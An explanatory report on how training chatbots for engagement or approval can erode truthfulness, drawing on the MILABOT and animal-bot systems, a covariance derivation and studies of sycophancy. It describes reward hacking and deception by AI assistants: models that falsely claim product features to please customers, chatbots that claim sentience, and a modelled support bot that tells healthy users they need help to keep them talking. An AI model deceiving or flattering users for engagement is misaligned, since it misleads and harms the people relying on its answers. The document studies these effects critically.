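Users gave MILABOT's best version an average score of 3.15 out of 5, compared with 2.92 across all teams in the competition. Its conversations averaged between 14.5 and 16 turns, which Serban and colleagues report was significantly more than for any other system.

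Another Montreal chatbot then used the fun facts. *The RLLChatbot* (Gontier, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) describes the team's entry for the 2017 ConvAI challenge, in which a chatbot and a person discussed a random paragraph of news. The MILABOT team let them use a list of about 2,000 facts, and the chatbot followed hand-written rules for when to offer one.

One rule dealt with boredom by counting user messages that were under three words long or contained only very common words. At the second such message, the bot tried to revive the conversation with a question, a fact or a remark about something in the article. The other rule, which Gontier and colleagues call an "exit door", had the bot offer a fact when no candidate response scored well enough. If the user had asked a question, the bot could first admit uncertainty, as in "I'm not sure. However, here's an interesting fact". In one conversation,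 a user asked what had happened in 1906, and the bot replied that it didn't know and offered a fact. By the strict standard, that answer is truthful if the fact is true, although it doesn't answer the user's question.

People didn't much like the bot's facts. After the competition, Gontier and colleagues paid crowdworkers to talk with the bot and choose its response at each turn from a list of candidates. The workers picked a fun fact 10% of the times one was available, and picked questions and remarks about people, places and things in the article 31% of the time. The comparison slightly favors the questions and remarks, because the opening choice never included a fact. Some of the more popular remarks were invented, such as "I met a Tibetan once, he was nice". The 31% also includes genuine questions, so it doesn't show that the workers liked the invented remarks.

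### How the animal bot builds a response

Cohen and colleagues kept the same division between proposing and choosing, but let the bot combine several utterances in one response. It works in a loop:

1. A language-understanding module identifies the animal under discussion and, if the bot has just asked something, whether the user accepted, refused or ignored the question.
2. Programs called content providers propose utterances, up to about 30 at a time. They draw on sources such as news and Google's database of facts, and their proposals include sounds, facts, quizzes and questions.
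3. A dialogue manager scores the proposals and picks one.
4. The providers make new proposals that take account of that choice, and the dialogue manager picks again, until it judges the response complete.
5. A separate model joins the chosen utterances, for example by replacing a repeated "male lions" with "they".

In one sample conversation, a user asks for the sound of a polar bear. The bot plays it and asks whether the user would like to hear a penguin. The user says yes, and the bot responds with three utterances: an acknowledgement, the penguin sound and the question "Which animal do you want to learn about next?" The user asks about polar bears again, and this time the bot gives a fact from a named website about how they behave "when they want to play".

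Some of the providers' proposals, such as questions and changes of animal, exist specifically to increase engagement. Reinforcement learning changed when and how often the dialogue manager chose these proposals, but did not create them.

The training data came from about a dozen paid evaluators, who held roughly 20,000 conversations with an earlier version of the bot. They rated each proposed utterance from −3 to 7, excluding zero. Ratings were positive for utterances that fit the conversation well and negative for those that didn't fit, ignored a user's question or repeated something. The earlier dialogue manager had learned to predict these ratings from about 1.5 million rated proposals, including those the bot hadn't chosen, and it picked whatever looked best at that moment. The new manager learned only from the 150,000 or so utterances the bot had said, because only those had affected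 what came next in the conversation.

### Scoring an utterance by its long-run value

The new dialogue manager used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates how much reward will follow from each possible action. For a conversation x and a proposed utterance a, a neural network estimates Q(x, a), the total discounted rating the bot can expect if it says a and then makes the best choice at every later step. During training, this estimate moves towards the target

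r + γ max Q(x′, a′),

where r is the rating for a, γ is the discount factor, x′ is the conversation at the next step, and the maximum covers the utterances a′ that the providers proposed there. The training loss is the squared difference between the estimate and the target.

Suppose the bot asks which animal the user wants next, and an evaluator rates the question 4. The user answers, and the best proposal at the next step has an estimated value of 10. With γ at 0.95, the target is 4 + 0.95 × 10 = 13.5. If the network's estimate for the question was 11, training raises it toward 13.5. If the user had left, there would be no next step and the target would be 4. The earlier dialogue manager would have learned a value of 4 in either case.

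The network's value estimates for later utterances are poor at first, but they improve from the end of the conversation backwards. It learns the value of closing utterances from their ratings, then uses those values to improve its estimates for the utterances before them.

The new dialogue manager learned from the earlier one's logs, without trying out its own choices. As a result, the network may overestimate the value of utterances that are rare in the logs, and the maximum in the target tends to select these overestimates. For some versions, Cohen and colleagues therefore used conservative Q-learning, which adds a penalty that keeps the policy closer to the behaviour in the logs. The drift penalty in standard training from human feedback serves a similar purpose.

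The reward has no term for length, but the policy gains by continuing as long as a typical utterance gets a positive rating. Before discounting, six utterances rated 5 are worth 30, while three are worth 15. The negative ratings limit this incentive, since repeating a fact to fill time would lose points.

Live engagement influenced the bot more directly at the end of the process, when Cohen and colleagues tested eight versions trained with reinforcement learning on real users and deployed the one that improved engagement most.

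### Why asking a question can pay

In a hypothetical example, the bot can give either a plain fact or a fact with a question attached. Evaluators rate the plain fact 5 and the fact with a question 4, but the user continues the conversation 50% of the time after the plain fact and 65% of the time after the fact with a question.

If the bot responds the same way every time, let V be the value of the conversation from any turn onwards. The bot collects the rating now and, with probability p, the same value again one turn later:

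V = rating + γpV, so V = rating / (1 − γp).

| Discount factor γ | Plain fact (rating 5, p = 0.5) | Fact with a question (rating 4, p = 0.65) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.8 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 10.5 |

The plain fact is the better choice when γ is 0, the two are equal at 0.8, and the question is better at 0.95. The question-asking bot averages 2.9 turns per conversation, compared with 2.0 for the other bot, although evaluators rate each of its turns lower.

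With the discount factor γ at 0.95, the question is better than the plain fact only if the chance that the user continues is above about 61%. If the question irritated users and that chance rose only to 55%, the plain fact would still be better.

In the real system, the chance that a conversation would continue came from the evaluators' conversations. Cohen and colleagues had told the evaluators to keep talking until the conversation went wrong or came to a natural end. Real users can leave whenever they like, so the policy might have learned behavior that kept paid evaluators talking but would not keep real users.

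### What changed for real users

In an A/B test in December 2021 and January 2022, Cohen and colleagues compared the new versions with a dialogue manager that predicted immediate ratings. These are the results for the version that Google deployed.

| Measure | Change from the earlier type of bot |
|---|---|
| Conversation length | +30% |
| Turns ending in a question | +20% |
| Fact-related content | +31% |
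| Different content providers used per conversation | +26% |
| Turns that change the animal, all conversations | −13% |
| Turns that change the animal, conversations about facts | +60% |
| Users going along with the bot's questions | +8% |
| Users refusing the bot's questions | +112% |
| Explicit positive feedback, such as "thank you" | +32% |
| Explicit negative feedback, such as "shut up" | −18% |

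The new bot switched animals less often than the old bot overall, but more often within conversations about facts. The overall rate fell because the new bot had more conversations about facts, which can stay with one animal for a while. Conversations about sounds move to a new animal at almost every turn, because there is little else to do after playing the sound.

This preference for facts makes sense given the reward, because a sound takes only one utterance, while a good supply of facts gives the bot many chances to earn a positive rating. In one pair of sample conversations, a user declines to hear about "today's animal". The old bot returns to animal sounds, the safer choice for the next turn. The new bot asks the user to choose an animal and moves on to facts.

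Cohen and colleagues also report that users cooperated with the bot's questions 9.5% less often. If users either accepted or refused every question, combining this with the reported increase in refusals implies that refusals rose only from about 11% of answers to about 19%. Cohen and colleagues consider this a reasonable trade-off for finding out what users want, because people who refused one suggestion often kept talking about animals. The fall in negative feedback supports their view. But refusals count as turns, so conversations were longer partly because users were turning down offers.

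Explicit feedback was at least ten times rarer than other follow-up messages, so it represents a small minority of users. The paper gives no error margins for the live results, and the deployed version was the best of eight, so its figures are probably somewhat inflated. But seven of the eight versions lengthened conversations, so the general effect is unlikely to be due to chance.

Two details make the cause harder to identify. A conversation could end because the bot scored its own best response too low, so the new version's conversations may have lasted longer partly because this happened less often. It's also unclear whether "20% more turns" ending in questions refers to the share of such turns or the number. If it refers to the number, the 30% increase in conversation length would account for the whole increase.

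### Evaluators and users preferred different bots

Before the live test, evaluators held 200 conversations with each version, without knowing which version they were using, and rated the overall experience on the same scale from −3 to 7. The earlier type of bot scored 5.67. The table shows the evaluators' ratings alongside the live results. "Recurrent" and "transformer" are the types of network that encoded the conversation. "Continuous" versions took the maximum in the training target over all possible encodings of an utterance, including ones no provider had proposed.

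| Version | γ | Evaluators' rating | Live length | Positive feedback | Negative feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (deployed) | 0.95 | 5.17 | +30% | +32% | −18% |
| Transformer | 0.95 | 5.71 | +23% | +9.7% | +8.6% |
| Transformer, conservative | 0.9 | 5.58 | +19% | +0.4% | −7.7% |
| Transformer, continuous | 0.9 | 5.86 | +18% | +6.8% | −14% |
| Recurrent, continuous | 0.9 | 6.04 | +14% | −20% | +1% |
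| Transformer, continuous and conservative | 0.9 | 5.46 | +8.9% | +5.8% | +15% |
| Recurrent, conservative | 0.9 | 6.48 | +3.6% | +42% | −7% |
| Transformer, trained end to end, conservative | 0.8 | 6.53 | −0.7% | −6% | +27% |

Across all eight versions, evaluators' ratings had a correlation of about −0.8 with the length of live conversations. The version they liked least lengthened conversations most, while the one they liked best didn't lengthen them at all. A statistical estimate from the old logs also failed to identify the version that lengthened conversations most. It favoured two recurrent versions that lengthened live conversations by only 3.6% and 14%.

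Cohen and colleagues suspect that evaluators care mostly about the quality of the current turn. The versions with a discount factor of 0.95 lengthened conversations most, while the one with 0.8 behaved much like the old bot and rarely changed the subject. However, the versions differed in other ways, and the team chose the discount factors mainly to keep training stable, so the table isn't enough to tell how much of the difference came from giving later rewards more weight. Because evaluators were doing a job, they might also continue after an awkward turn that would make a user leave, and they had less reason to care when the bot found a subject they liked.

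Other teams had similar trouble with ratings. The MILABOT team found that crowdworkers rated generic replies too highly. Such a reply can be acceptable once but annoying when the bot keeps using it, so the team lowered those ratings by hand. Gontier and colleagues later trained a Q-learning scorer with a discount factor of 0.99 and checked how often its top choice matched the response a crowdworker had picked. It matched about 17% of the time, while a scorer trained on the immediate choice matched 39%. This test didn't measure how a response affected the rest of the conversation, so a scorer could do poorly on it even if its choices led to better conversations.

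The conservative recurrent version had the largest increase in positive feedback, 42%, and some decrease in negative feedback, but it lengthened conversations by only 3.6%. This suggests that people can be more pleased with a bot without talking to it for much longer. Evaluators also liked this version, so the results don't simply show that users were right and evaluators were wrong. A team that had chosen by positive feedback instead of engagement might have deployed it.

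### How people respond to other chatbots' questions

The animal bot's questions mostly offered more content. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) examined whether the kind of question matters. They used a language model to sort the assistant's questions by type in four public collections of conversations. The assistant was a language model in three of the collections, and people wrote its side in the fourth. Curiosity-oriented questions explore a topic or the user's reasoning, such as "What assumptions are you making?" Other questions ask for details of a task or keep the conversation open, such as "Would you like me to continue?"

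Most questions were the more practical kind. In WildChat, 19,755 of 50,989 genuine questions to the user (39%) were curiosity-oriented. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large collection, the share was 21%. Among the other questions in WildChat, those that merely kept the conversation going were one of the most common types.

Borah and colleagues then paired each curiosity-oriented question with another question from the same model family and on the same broad topic, and compared the users' next messages. After adjustment for earlier differences, messages following curiosity-oriented questions were about 11 words longer in WildChat and 6 words longer in LMSYS-Chat-1M. A language model judge also found curiosity in them more often, by about 12 and 10 percentage points. But users did not reliably ask more questions themselves. The share who did was 2 points higher in WildChat and 3.5 points lower in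 LMSYS-Chat-1M.

The questions may not have caused these differences. Users who received curiosity-oriented questions had already been writing longer messages with more signs of reasoning, and the pairing only partly corrected for this. When Borah and colleagues followed a separate sample for five more user turns, they found no clear difference in curiosity at any point. They also compared types of question with each other, so the results can't show whether asking any question keeps people talking longer than asking none. The conversations were with older models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

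In a separate experiment, 50 participants compared three responses to the same message: a direct answer, a practical question and a curiosity-oriented question. They most often preferred the direct answer and found it the most natural, but they more often chose the curiosity-oriented question as the one that would make them want to keep thinking or asking about the topic. Preference and engagement had diverged in much the same way with the animal bot. Participants were more open to questions when someone wanted advice or creative help than when someone wanted an explanation, and asking for a lion's roar is probably closer to wanting an explanation.

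### Why the training didn't affect the accuracy of the facts

The animal bot's dialogue manager couldn't make up facts because it could only choose from what the content providers proposed. Some providers filled templates with structured data, and others quoted text word for word and named the source. Reinforcement learning didn't change the providers, so the policy could make a false claim only if a provider had found it somewhere, even if the claim might have earned more reward.

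The model that joined utterances could keep each word, delete it or replace it with a phrase from a small fixed vocabulary. A misplaced "they" could therefore attach a fact to the wrong animal, but the model had little room to add a new claim.

Cohen and Boutilier say that this design gives the assistant full control over the "source, correctness, and quality" of its content. That control depends on the people who choose the sources. The assistant can accurately quote a website that is wrong, and a listener may remember the claim without the attribution. RLLChatbot's list of facts included the popular exaggeration that Superman appears in every episode of *Seinfeld*. A policy trained on ratings couldn't write new items of this kind, but it could learn to pick existing ones more often if they pleased people. Neither the evaluators' rating scale nor the live measures checked accuracy, so the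 experiment can't rule this out.

Separating the choice of content from its creation is also one way to keep newer chatbots truthful, but it limits them to material someone has already collected. Cohen and Boutilier planned to use reinforcement learning with large language models, which write their own sentences. Such a model could propose an invented fact alongside the real ones. In the earlier example, if evaluators rated the invented fact 5 and users continued 60% of the time, it would be worth 11.6 with γ at 0.95. The true fact with a question was worth 10.5 and the plain true fact 9.5, so the policy would learn to choose the invented one.

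## Why an engaging answer need not be a true one

Training a chatbot for engagement makes it less truthful when its false statements tend to earn more reward than its true ones, and more truthful when they tend to earn less. A short calculation makes this rule exact for an idealised form of training, and shows that a chatbot can become less truthful even if users find true and false surprises equally engaging.

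### How training changes the share of true answers

In the standard method, training maximises a chatbot's average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. For a single prompt, write p₀(y) for the probability that the original model gives response y, and r(y) for that response's reward. The best possible policy is then

pₖ(y) = p₀(y) e^(k r(y)) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number k is 1 divided by the weight of the penalty, so it measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. At k = 0 nothing changes. At k = 5, a response that earns 0.2 more than another gains on it by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

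*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same formula for the ideal result of training whether rewards come from human preferences or automatic checks of correctness. Real training algorithms only approximate that result. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) compares this training to updating a belief on new evidence. With an engagement reward, the evidence is about what keeps people talking rather than whether the answer is true.

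Now let t(y) be 1 if a response is truthful and 0 if it isn't, and let T be the average of t under the current policy, which is the share of truthful responses. Differentiating the formula shows how fast each response's probability changes as k grows:

dpₖ(y)/dk = pₖ(y) (r(y) − r̄),

where r̄ is the current average reward. Responses that earn more than average become more common, and the rest become rarer. Multiplying by t(y) and adding up over all responses gives

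dT/dk = Σ pₖ(y) (r(y) − r̄) t(y) = Cov(r, t).

This is the covariance of reward and truth under the current policy, which is positive if true responses tend to have higher rewards than false ones and negative if they tend to have lower rewards. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove the same relation for any bounded measure of a chatbot's behaviour and apply it to agreement with users' mistakes.

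Because t is always 0 or 1, the covariance has a simpler form:

Cov(r, t) = T(1 − T) × (average reward of true responses − average reward of false responses).

Truthfulness therefore falls only where false responses currently receive more reward on average than true ones. If the model hardly ever produces a falsehood, T(1 − T) is close to zero, so a small amount of training does little harm. If it can't produce a particular falsehood at all, p₀ is zero and no reward can make that falsehood appear. This is roughly the case for Google's animal bot, which uses vetted content.

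### Three facts about lions

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a fact about lions. 60% of the original model's drafts contain the plain, true fact that lions live in groups, and earn a reward of 0.2. Another 30% contain the piano comparison, which is surprising and true, and earn 0.5. The other 10% contain the claim that lions roar only under a full moon, which is surprising and false.

If users find the full moon more striking than the piano, the false claim might earn 0.7. At k = 5 the three probabilities are then in proportion to

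0.6 × e^1 = 1.63, 0.3 × e^2.5 = 3.65 and 0.1 × e^3.5 = 3.31,

so the false claim's share is 3.31 / 8.60, or 38.5%. The table gives its share for other rewards and other values of k.

| Reward for the false claim | Before training | k = 5 | k = 10 | As k grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10% | 38.5% | 69.1% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 18.7% | 23.3% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 10% | 12.3% | 10.0% | 0% |
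| 0.1 | 10% | 3.0% | 0.6% | 0% |

If users catch the falsehood and its reward is only 0.1, training nearly eliminates it. But if its reward is 0.5, the same as the piano comparison's, its share almost doubles at k = 5. In that case, surprising truths and surprising falsehoods get the same reward, and both get more than plain claims. The share of falsehoods grows because a quarter of the surprising drafts are false and none of the plain ones are. If a quarter of the plain drafts were false too, the share of falsehoods would stay at 25% throughout.

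So a developer can't keep a chatbot truthful just by making sure that the reward doesn't favour lies. The true drafts earn 0.3 on average at the start, so truthfulness rises straight away only if the false claim earns less than that. If the false claim earns 0.4, which is still less than the piano comparison earns, its share goes up at first because training is replacing plain facts with surprising claims, both true and false. Its share starts to fall only when the true drafts' average passes 0.4, at a k of about 4.6.

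Shapira and colleagues point out that a few responses with extremely high rewards can also reverse the direction of change under strong training. For example, if 9% of the drafts are dull falsehoods with a reward of 0.1 and 1% are sensational falsehoods with a reward of 1.0, the false drafts average 0.19, less than the true ones. At k = 1 the share of false drafts falls slightly, to 9.4%, so a developer who tested the chatbot early in training would see an improvement. At k = 5 the share is 23.6%, and nearly all of those drafts make the sensational claim.

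Reranking, in which a system picks the highest-scoring of several drafts, has a similar effect. With four drafts, as in the Chai app, the user gets the false claim 34% of the time when it scores 0.7, 22% of the time when it ties with the piano comparison, and once in 10,000 times when it scores 0.1. Shapira and colleagues derive a matching covariance formula for reranking that uses a response's rank among possible responses instead of its exact score.

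### Do real reward models favour false answers?

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on questions with known answers. They added a mistaken hint from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the responses that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average.

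They then reranked a chatbot's ordinary responses to the same prompts. As the theory predicts, the effect of choosing from more candidates depended on the sign of the reward gap. The winning response became more likely to endorse the user's mistake on prompts where endorsing it had scored higher, and more likely to correct the user on the others.

Public reward models like these learn from people's preferences, not from replies or return visits, so the 30–40% figure may not carry over to engagement training, where it could be worse. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters favour agreement most when they wrote the prompt themselves, because a response that endorses a mistake in the prompt is then endorsing their own mistake. They didn't test this, but a reply, a heart or a return visit always comes from the person who wrote the prompt. The experiments in *Machine Bullshit* and *Moloch's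 Bargain* are more direct tests of which direction the effect goes.

### Whether users notice

In the lion example, the false claim earned 0.1 only because users caught it. People often ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer, so they can't recognize a false one from memory.

A chatbot's manner can also make a false answer more believable. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one prepared prompt, and it replied with false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

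Liao and Sundar attribute the effect to what they call the negative machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. The conversational assistant triggered this assumption less, so people were less wary.

They also tested three ways to prompt checking: a small warning icon, a button that people had to click before going on, and an optional button. The icon alone didn't reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those given the optional button clicked it. Some of them may already have been suspicious.

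The experiment suggests that a conversational manner reduces the penalty for mistakes. In the lion example, that would raise the false claim's reward from 0.1 towards 0.5. Engagement training may cause this change by itself, since it can make a chatbot chattier as well as change what it claims. But every answer in the experiment was false, so it can't show that false answers get more reward than true ones. Liao and Sundar also measured belief after a single exchange, not whether people kept using the assistant.

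The evidence on whether attention-getting claims are more often false comes mostly from social media. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with people from seven large platforms. Many of them had found that posts with higher predicted engagement tended to be of lower quality, and some had found that this pattern was stronger for politics and health. The paper also cites a BuzzFeed analysis in which half of the most engaging Facebook posts about the 2016 US election were misinformation, far above the usual rate.

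Quality depends on more than truth, including whether a post is spam or clickbait. People also wrote many of those posts to compete for attention, whereas a chatbot's drafts come from its own network, and its surprising claims could be more or less reliable than its plain ones. They're probably less reliable, since a plain fact usually appears many times in the training data and a strange one only rarely.

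### False claims that went with longer conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examines falsehood and engagement in chatbot use more directly. Its logs contain 391,562 messages from 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. The researchers found these people through a survey, a support organisation and journalists, and kept only logs that showed signs of delusion.

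The researchers used a language model to label each message, for example by whether the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient. The chatbot did so in 21.2% of its messages. They then estimated how the number of messages left in a conversation varied with each label, adjusting for the message's position in the conversation. The rest of the conversation was over 50% longer on average after a false claim of sentience, and more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest.

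These are correlations, and users may have prompted the claims. In the logs, when a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience within the next three messages.

This sample probably leaves out anyone who found the claim of sentience ridiculous and closed the app. Across all users, such claims could just as well shorten conversations.

But training may reinforce a behavior that merely correlates with engagement, as it did when Meta's chatbot, trained on heart reactions, learned to say goodbye. A reward model trained on logs like these to predict conversation length might score claims of sentience highly even if those claims had never made a conversation longer.

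### A chatbot that gains by misreporting

*Sweet Little Lies* models an emotional support chatbot whose user is in a bad state, and needs support, with probability p, and is otherwise in a good state. The chatbot knows which state the user is in and chooses which state to report to them. The user keeps talking only if they think the chance that they are in a bad state is at least x. The chatbot gets a payoff of 1 if the user keeps talking and 0 if not.

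If p is above x, the user talks anyway and the chatbot gains nothing by lying. If p is below x, its best strategy is to tell the truth to everyone in a bad state, and to tell people in a good state that they are in a bad one with probability

q = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x)/x.

If it lied any more often, users would stop acting on what it said.

Suppose that one user in five needs support, and that users keep talking only if they are at least 50% sure they need it. A truthful chatbot would keep 20% of users. The chatbot that maximizes engagement would also tell a quarter of the users who are fine that they need support, which would keep another 20% and double its engagement. When it tells a user that they need support, it would be right half the time, which is just enough for the user to stay.

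If users want to be 80% sure before they talk, the chatbot can mislead only 6.25% of the people who are fine, and it keeps 25% of users in all. Above a threshold of 20%, more sceptical users get more truthful messages. Users with a threshold below 20% would talk anyway, so the chatbot gains nothing by lying to them. It lies most to users just above 20%, because they need only a little persuading.

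Self-knowledge also protects users in this model. With the threshold at 50%, the rate of lying falls from 25% to 6.25% if users' own sense of how they are is right 80% of the time. This assumes that the chatbot aims to convince even the users who feel well. For some values of p and x, it would do better to lie more often and keep only the users who already feel low.

*Sweet Little Lies* concludes that the deception doesn't leave users worse off, because their expected payoff is the same as with no messages. A truthful chatbot is a more natural comparison. Users in the model gain 1 − x from talking when they need support, and x from not talking when they don't. With p at 0.2 and x at 0.5, a silent chatbot and a misleading one both give them 0.4 on average, while a truthful one gives them 0.5, so the deception removes the entire 0.1 that users could have gained from the chatbot's knowledge.

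The model also assumes that users know how often the chatbot lies. Real users have to guess, and Liao and Sundar's results suggest that a conversational manner could lead them to underestimate it. A chatbot could then get away with more lies than the formula allows.

### Do users leave when they find errors?

The covariance calculation treats each response's reward as fixed, but in *Sweet Little Lies* users trust the chatbot less the more it lies, which limits how much it gains by lying. The same idea supports the main argument that engagement training could favour accuracy, which is that people who discover errors will stop using the chatbot, so a developer who rewards long-run retention also rewards truth.

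How well this works depends on how many users discover that a claim is false. Suppose the full moon claim earns a reward of 0.7 at first, but everyone who discovers the error leaves, and each departure reduces later reward by 4. If 5% of users discover it, the claim's average reward falls to 0.5, the same as the piano comparison's, and training still makes the chatbot less truthful. Truthfulness rises from the start only if more than 10% discover the error.

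The best evidence for the argument comes from search engines and social media. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects experience from 15 online platforms. Short and long experiments usually showed effects in the same direction, but changes to content quality were one of the main exceptions.

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bing made its search results less relevant on purpose | Users put more effort into refining their searches | Users came back less often |
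| Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month | Lower activity after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in a comparison group after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent higher than in the control group after a year |

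These cases show that better quality can raise retention, given enough time. But Sigerson and colleagues cite a survey of 13 organisations in which most experiments lasted two weeks or less. Even Chai's thirty-day tests would probably have been too short to catch the reversals at YouTube and Facebook. People can also see that a search result is useless or a headline is clickbait, but they often cannot tell that an answer is false.

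Chatbot users do seem to leave after obvious failures. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, studied Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI. Only 10% of first-time users who met a catastrophic error came back, compared with 53% of those whose first experience was successful. In Asta's question-answering tool, users also clicked on the evidence behind its claims 27% more often by their fourth query than on their first, which is some sign that people were learning to check.

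Errors that users can't see may have no such effect. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined ChatGPT conversations in which people asked for things that the model couldn't do. When they asked for images or other output that wasn't text, the model typically replied that it couldn't produce them, and none of the 62 users tried again in another conversation. When they asked it to read a web page, it sometimes answered as if it had, and 26 of 144 users (18%) asked for web access again in other conversations. The researchers suggest that these users never got clear evidence of failure. They also note that people whose requests failed visibly may have stopped using the assistant. Either way, an honest "I can't" may have led to fewer repeat requests than a made-up answer did.

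Some users, evidently including students with an assignment to finish, keep using a chatbot even when they notice its mistakes. In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), unintended or inconsistent answers were associated with longer use, and one student continued through 141 turns of errors. Errors may not be the reason for the longer use, because someone who uses a chatbot for longer has more chances to encounter one.

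Others may come back because a chatbot told them what they wanted to hear. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who had talked to a sycophantic model rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. This is weaker evidence than the platforms' long experiments because it measures stated intentions rather than return visits, but it suggests the opposite and concerns chatbots.

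Whether users notice a false answer probably depends on what they do with it. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people rated their chatbot conversations over two weeks and rated 71 of them again later. When they changed their minds about accuracy, they mostly lowered their ratings, though the average change wasn't statistically significant. They reconsidered after running the code, trying the recipe or consulting another source. A coding assistant that invents a function will often lose credibility within minutes, when the program fails, but a user who believes a chatbot's false claim that lions roar only under a full moon may never have a reason to check it.

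## Experiments that measured truthfulness after training for approval or attention

Several research teams have trained language models to win approval or attention and then checked the models' statements against known facts. Most of the trained models made more false or misleading claims than before, in one case nearly six times as many. But none of the teams rewarded replies, conversation length or return visits, so their results are only indirect evidence about engagement training. The rewards closest to engagement were satisfaction after a short chat, a thumbs-up, and a reader's choice between two posts.

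### Answers that users can't check

The largest effect comes from a simulated shop. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, as shopping assistants. A customer chooses between three products and needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television. Only the assistant can see the table of features, so the customer has to ask.

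A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and provided the reward. It compared two conversations and picked the more satisfying one, without knowing whether the product it had chosen had the feature. Liang and colleagues trained the assistants on 10,000 of these choices. Honestly saying that no television has 8K resolution disappoints the customer, but the rating doesn't penalize a false yes because the customer finds out only after giving it. After training, one assistant said that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

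In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues tested these assistants by varying one fact. They made three sets from 1,200 shopping scenarios, in which the cheapest product had the feature, lacked it, or came with no information about it. Another language model classified the assistant's statements about the feature as yes, no or uncertain. The table shows the percentage of Llama-3-8b's answers in each category before and after training.

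| Assistant's information | Said yes | Said uncertain | Said no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5 → 97.8 | 8.8 → 1.0 | 3.7 → 1.2 |
| Not specified | 20.9 → 84.5 | 62.3 → 9.7 | 16.8 → 5.8 |
| Feature absent | 11.8 → 67.9 | 26.3 → 6.3 | 61.9 → 25.8 |

When the product lacked the feature, the share of answers that falsely said it had the feature rose from 11.8% to 67.9%, and for Llama-2-7b from 18.8% to 70.9%. When the table didn't specify whether the product had the feature, the trained assistants said it did about four times in five, which was unsupported but not necessarily false. The covariance relation predicts a change in this direction, because false answers pleased the simulated customer more than true ones.

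To put the whole table into one number, Liang and colleagues used Cramér's V, which measures how strongly two classifications go together. The calculation starts from what the table would look like if the assistant's claims had nothing to do with the facts. Before training, the assistant said yes in 40% of all cases, so without any connection it would have said yes about 40% of the time in every row. It actually said yes 87.5%, 20.9% and 11.8% of the time. The statistic

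χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

adds up such gaps over all nine cells, using counts of answers. For a table with three rows and three columns,

V = √(χ² / 2n),

where n is the number of answers. V is 0 if the assistant makes the same mix of claims whatever the facts are, and 1 if the facts completely determine the claim.

V fell from 0.575 to 0.269. After training, the assistant said yes 83% of the time overall and at least two-thirds of the time in every row, so the customer could learn much less about the product from its answer. For Llama-2-7b, the same formula gives a fall from about 0.43 to 0.21. V measures association rather than accuracy, so an assistant that always said the opposite of the truth would also score 1. Both assistants here moved towards saying yes, not towards reversing the truth.

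### Did the model still know the truth?

Training might have caused the false claims by damaging the model's grasp of the facts. To check, Liang and colleagues asked the model a multiple-choice question about the feature and treated the probability it gave to "yes" as its belief, p. They then compared p with the claim y that the model had made to the customer, where y is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Their measure, the Bullshit Index, is

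1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between p and y. The index is near 0 if the model's claims closely follow its beliefs, and 1 if the two are unrelated. A consistent liar also scores near 0, because its claims still depend on its beliefs, only in reverse.

The index rose by 0.285 after training (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The assistants claimed more often that features were present, especially where their measured belief was low. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, but not much more confused about it.

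This is reasonable evidence, but the product table was in the assistant's prompt throughout, so an intact belief means only that the model could still read the table. The experiment provides little evidence about facts that a model has to recall from training, such as the height of a lion. The probability that a model assigns to a multiple-choice answer may also differ from whatever guides its free-form replies to customers.

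The training satisfied the simulated customer, as intended. More than 80% of answers received the top rating, which Liang and colleagues report as a 48% increase. In *RLHS*, they also tested a Llama-3-8b assistant on people, as part of a study with 200 participants. Those who used the approval-trained version rated it 3.74 out of 5 on average just after the conversation. Once they learned whether their purchase met their needs, the average fell to 2.65. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64%.

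The participants' first ratings did not correlate significantly with how well they had done, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have had little sign of a problem. But the participants did not supply the reward that trained the assistant. The study also compared the assistant with another trained version rather than with the original model, so it can't show how much the training worsened people's choices.

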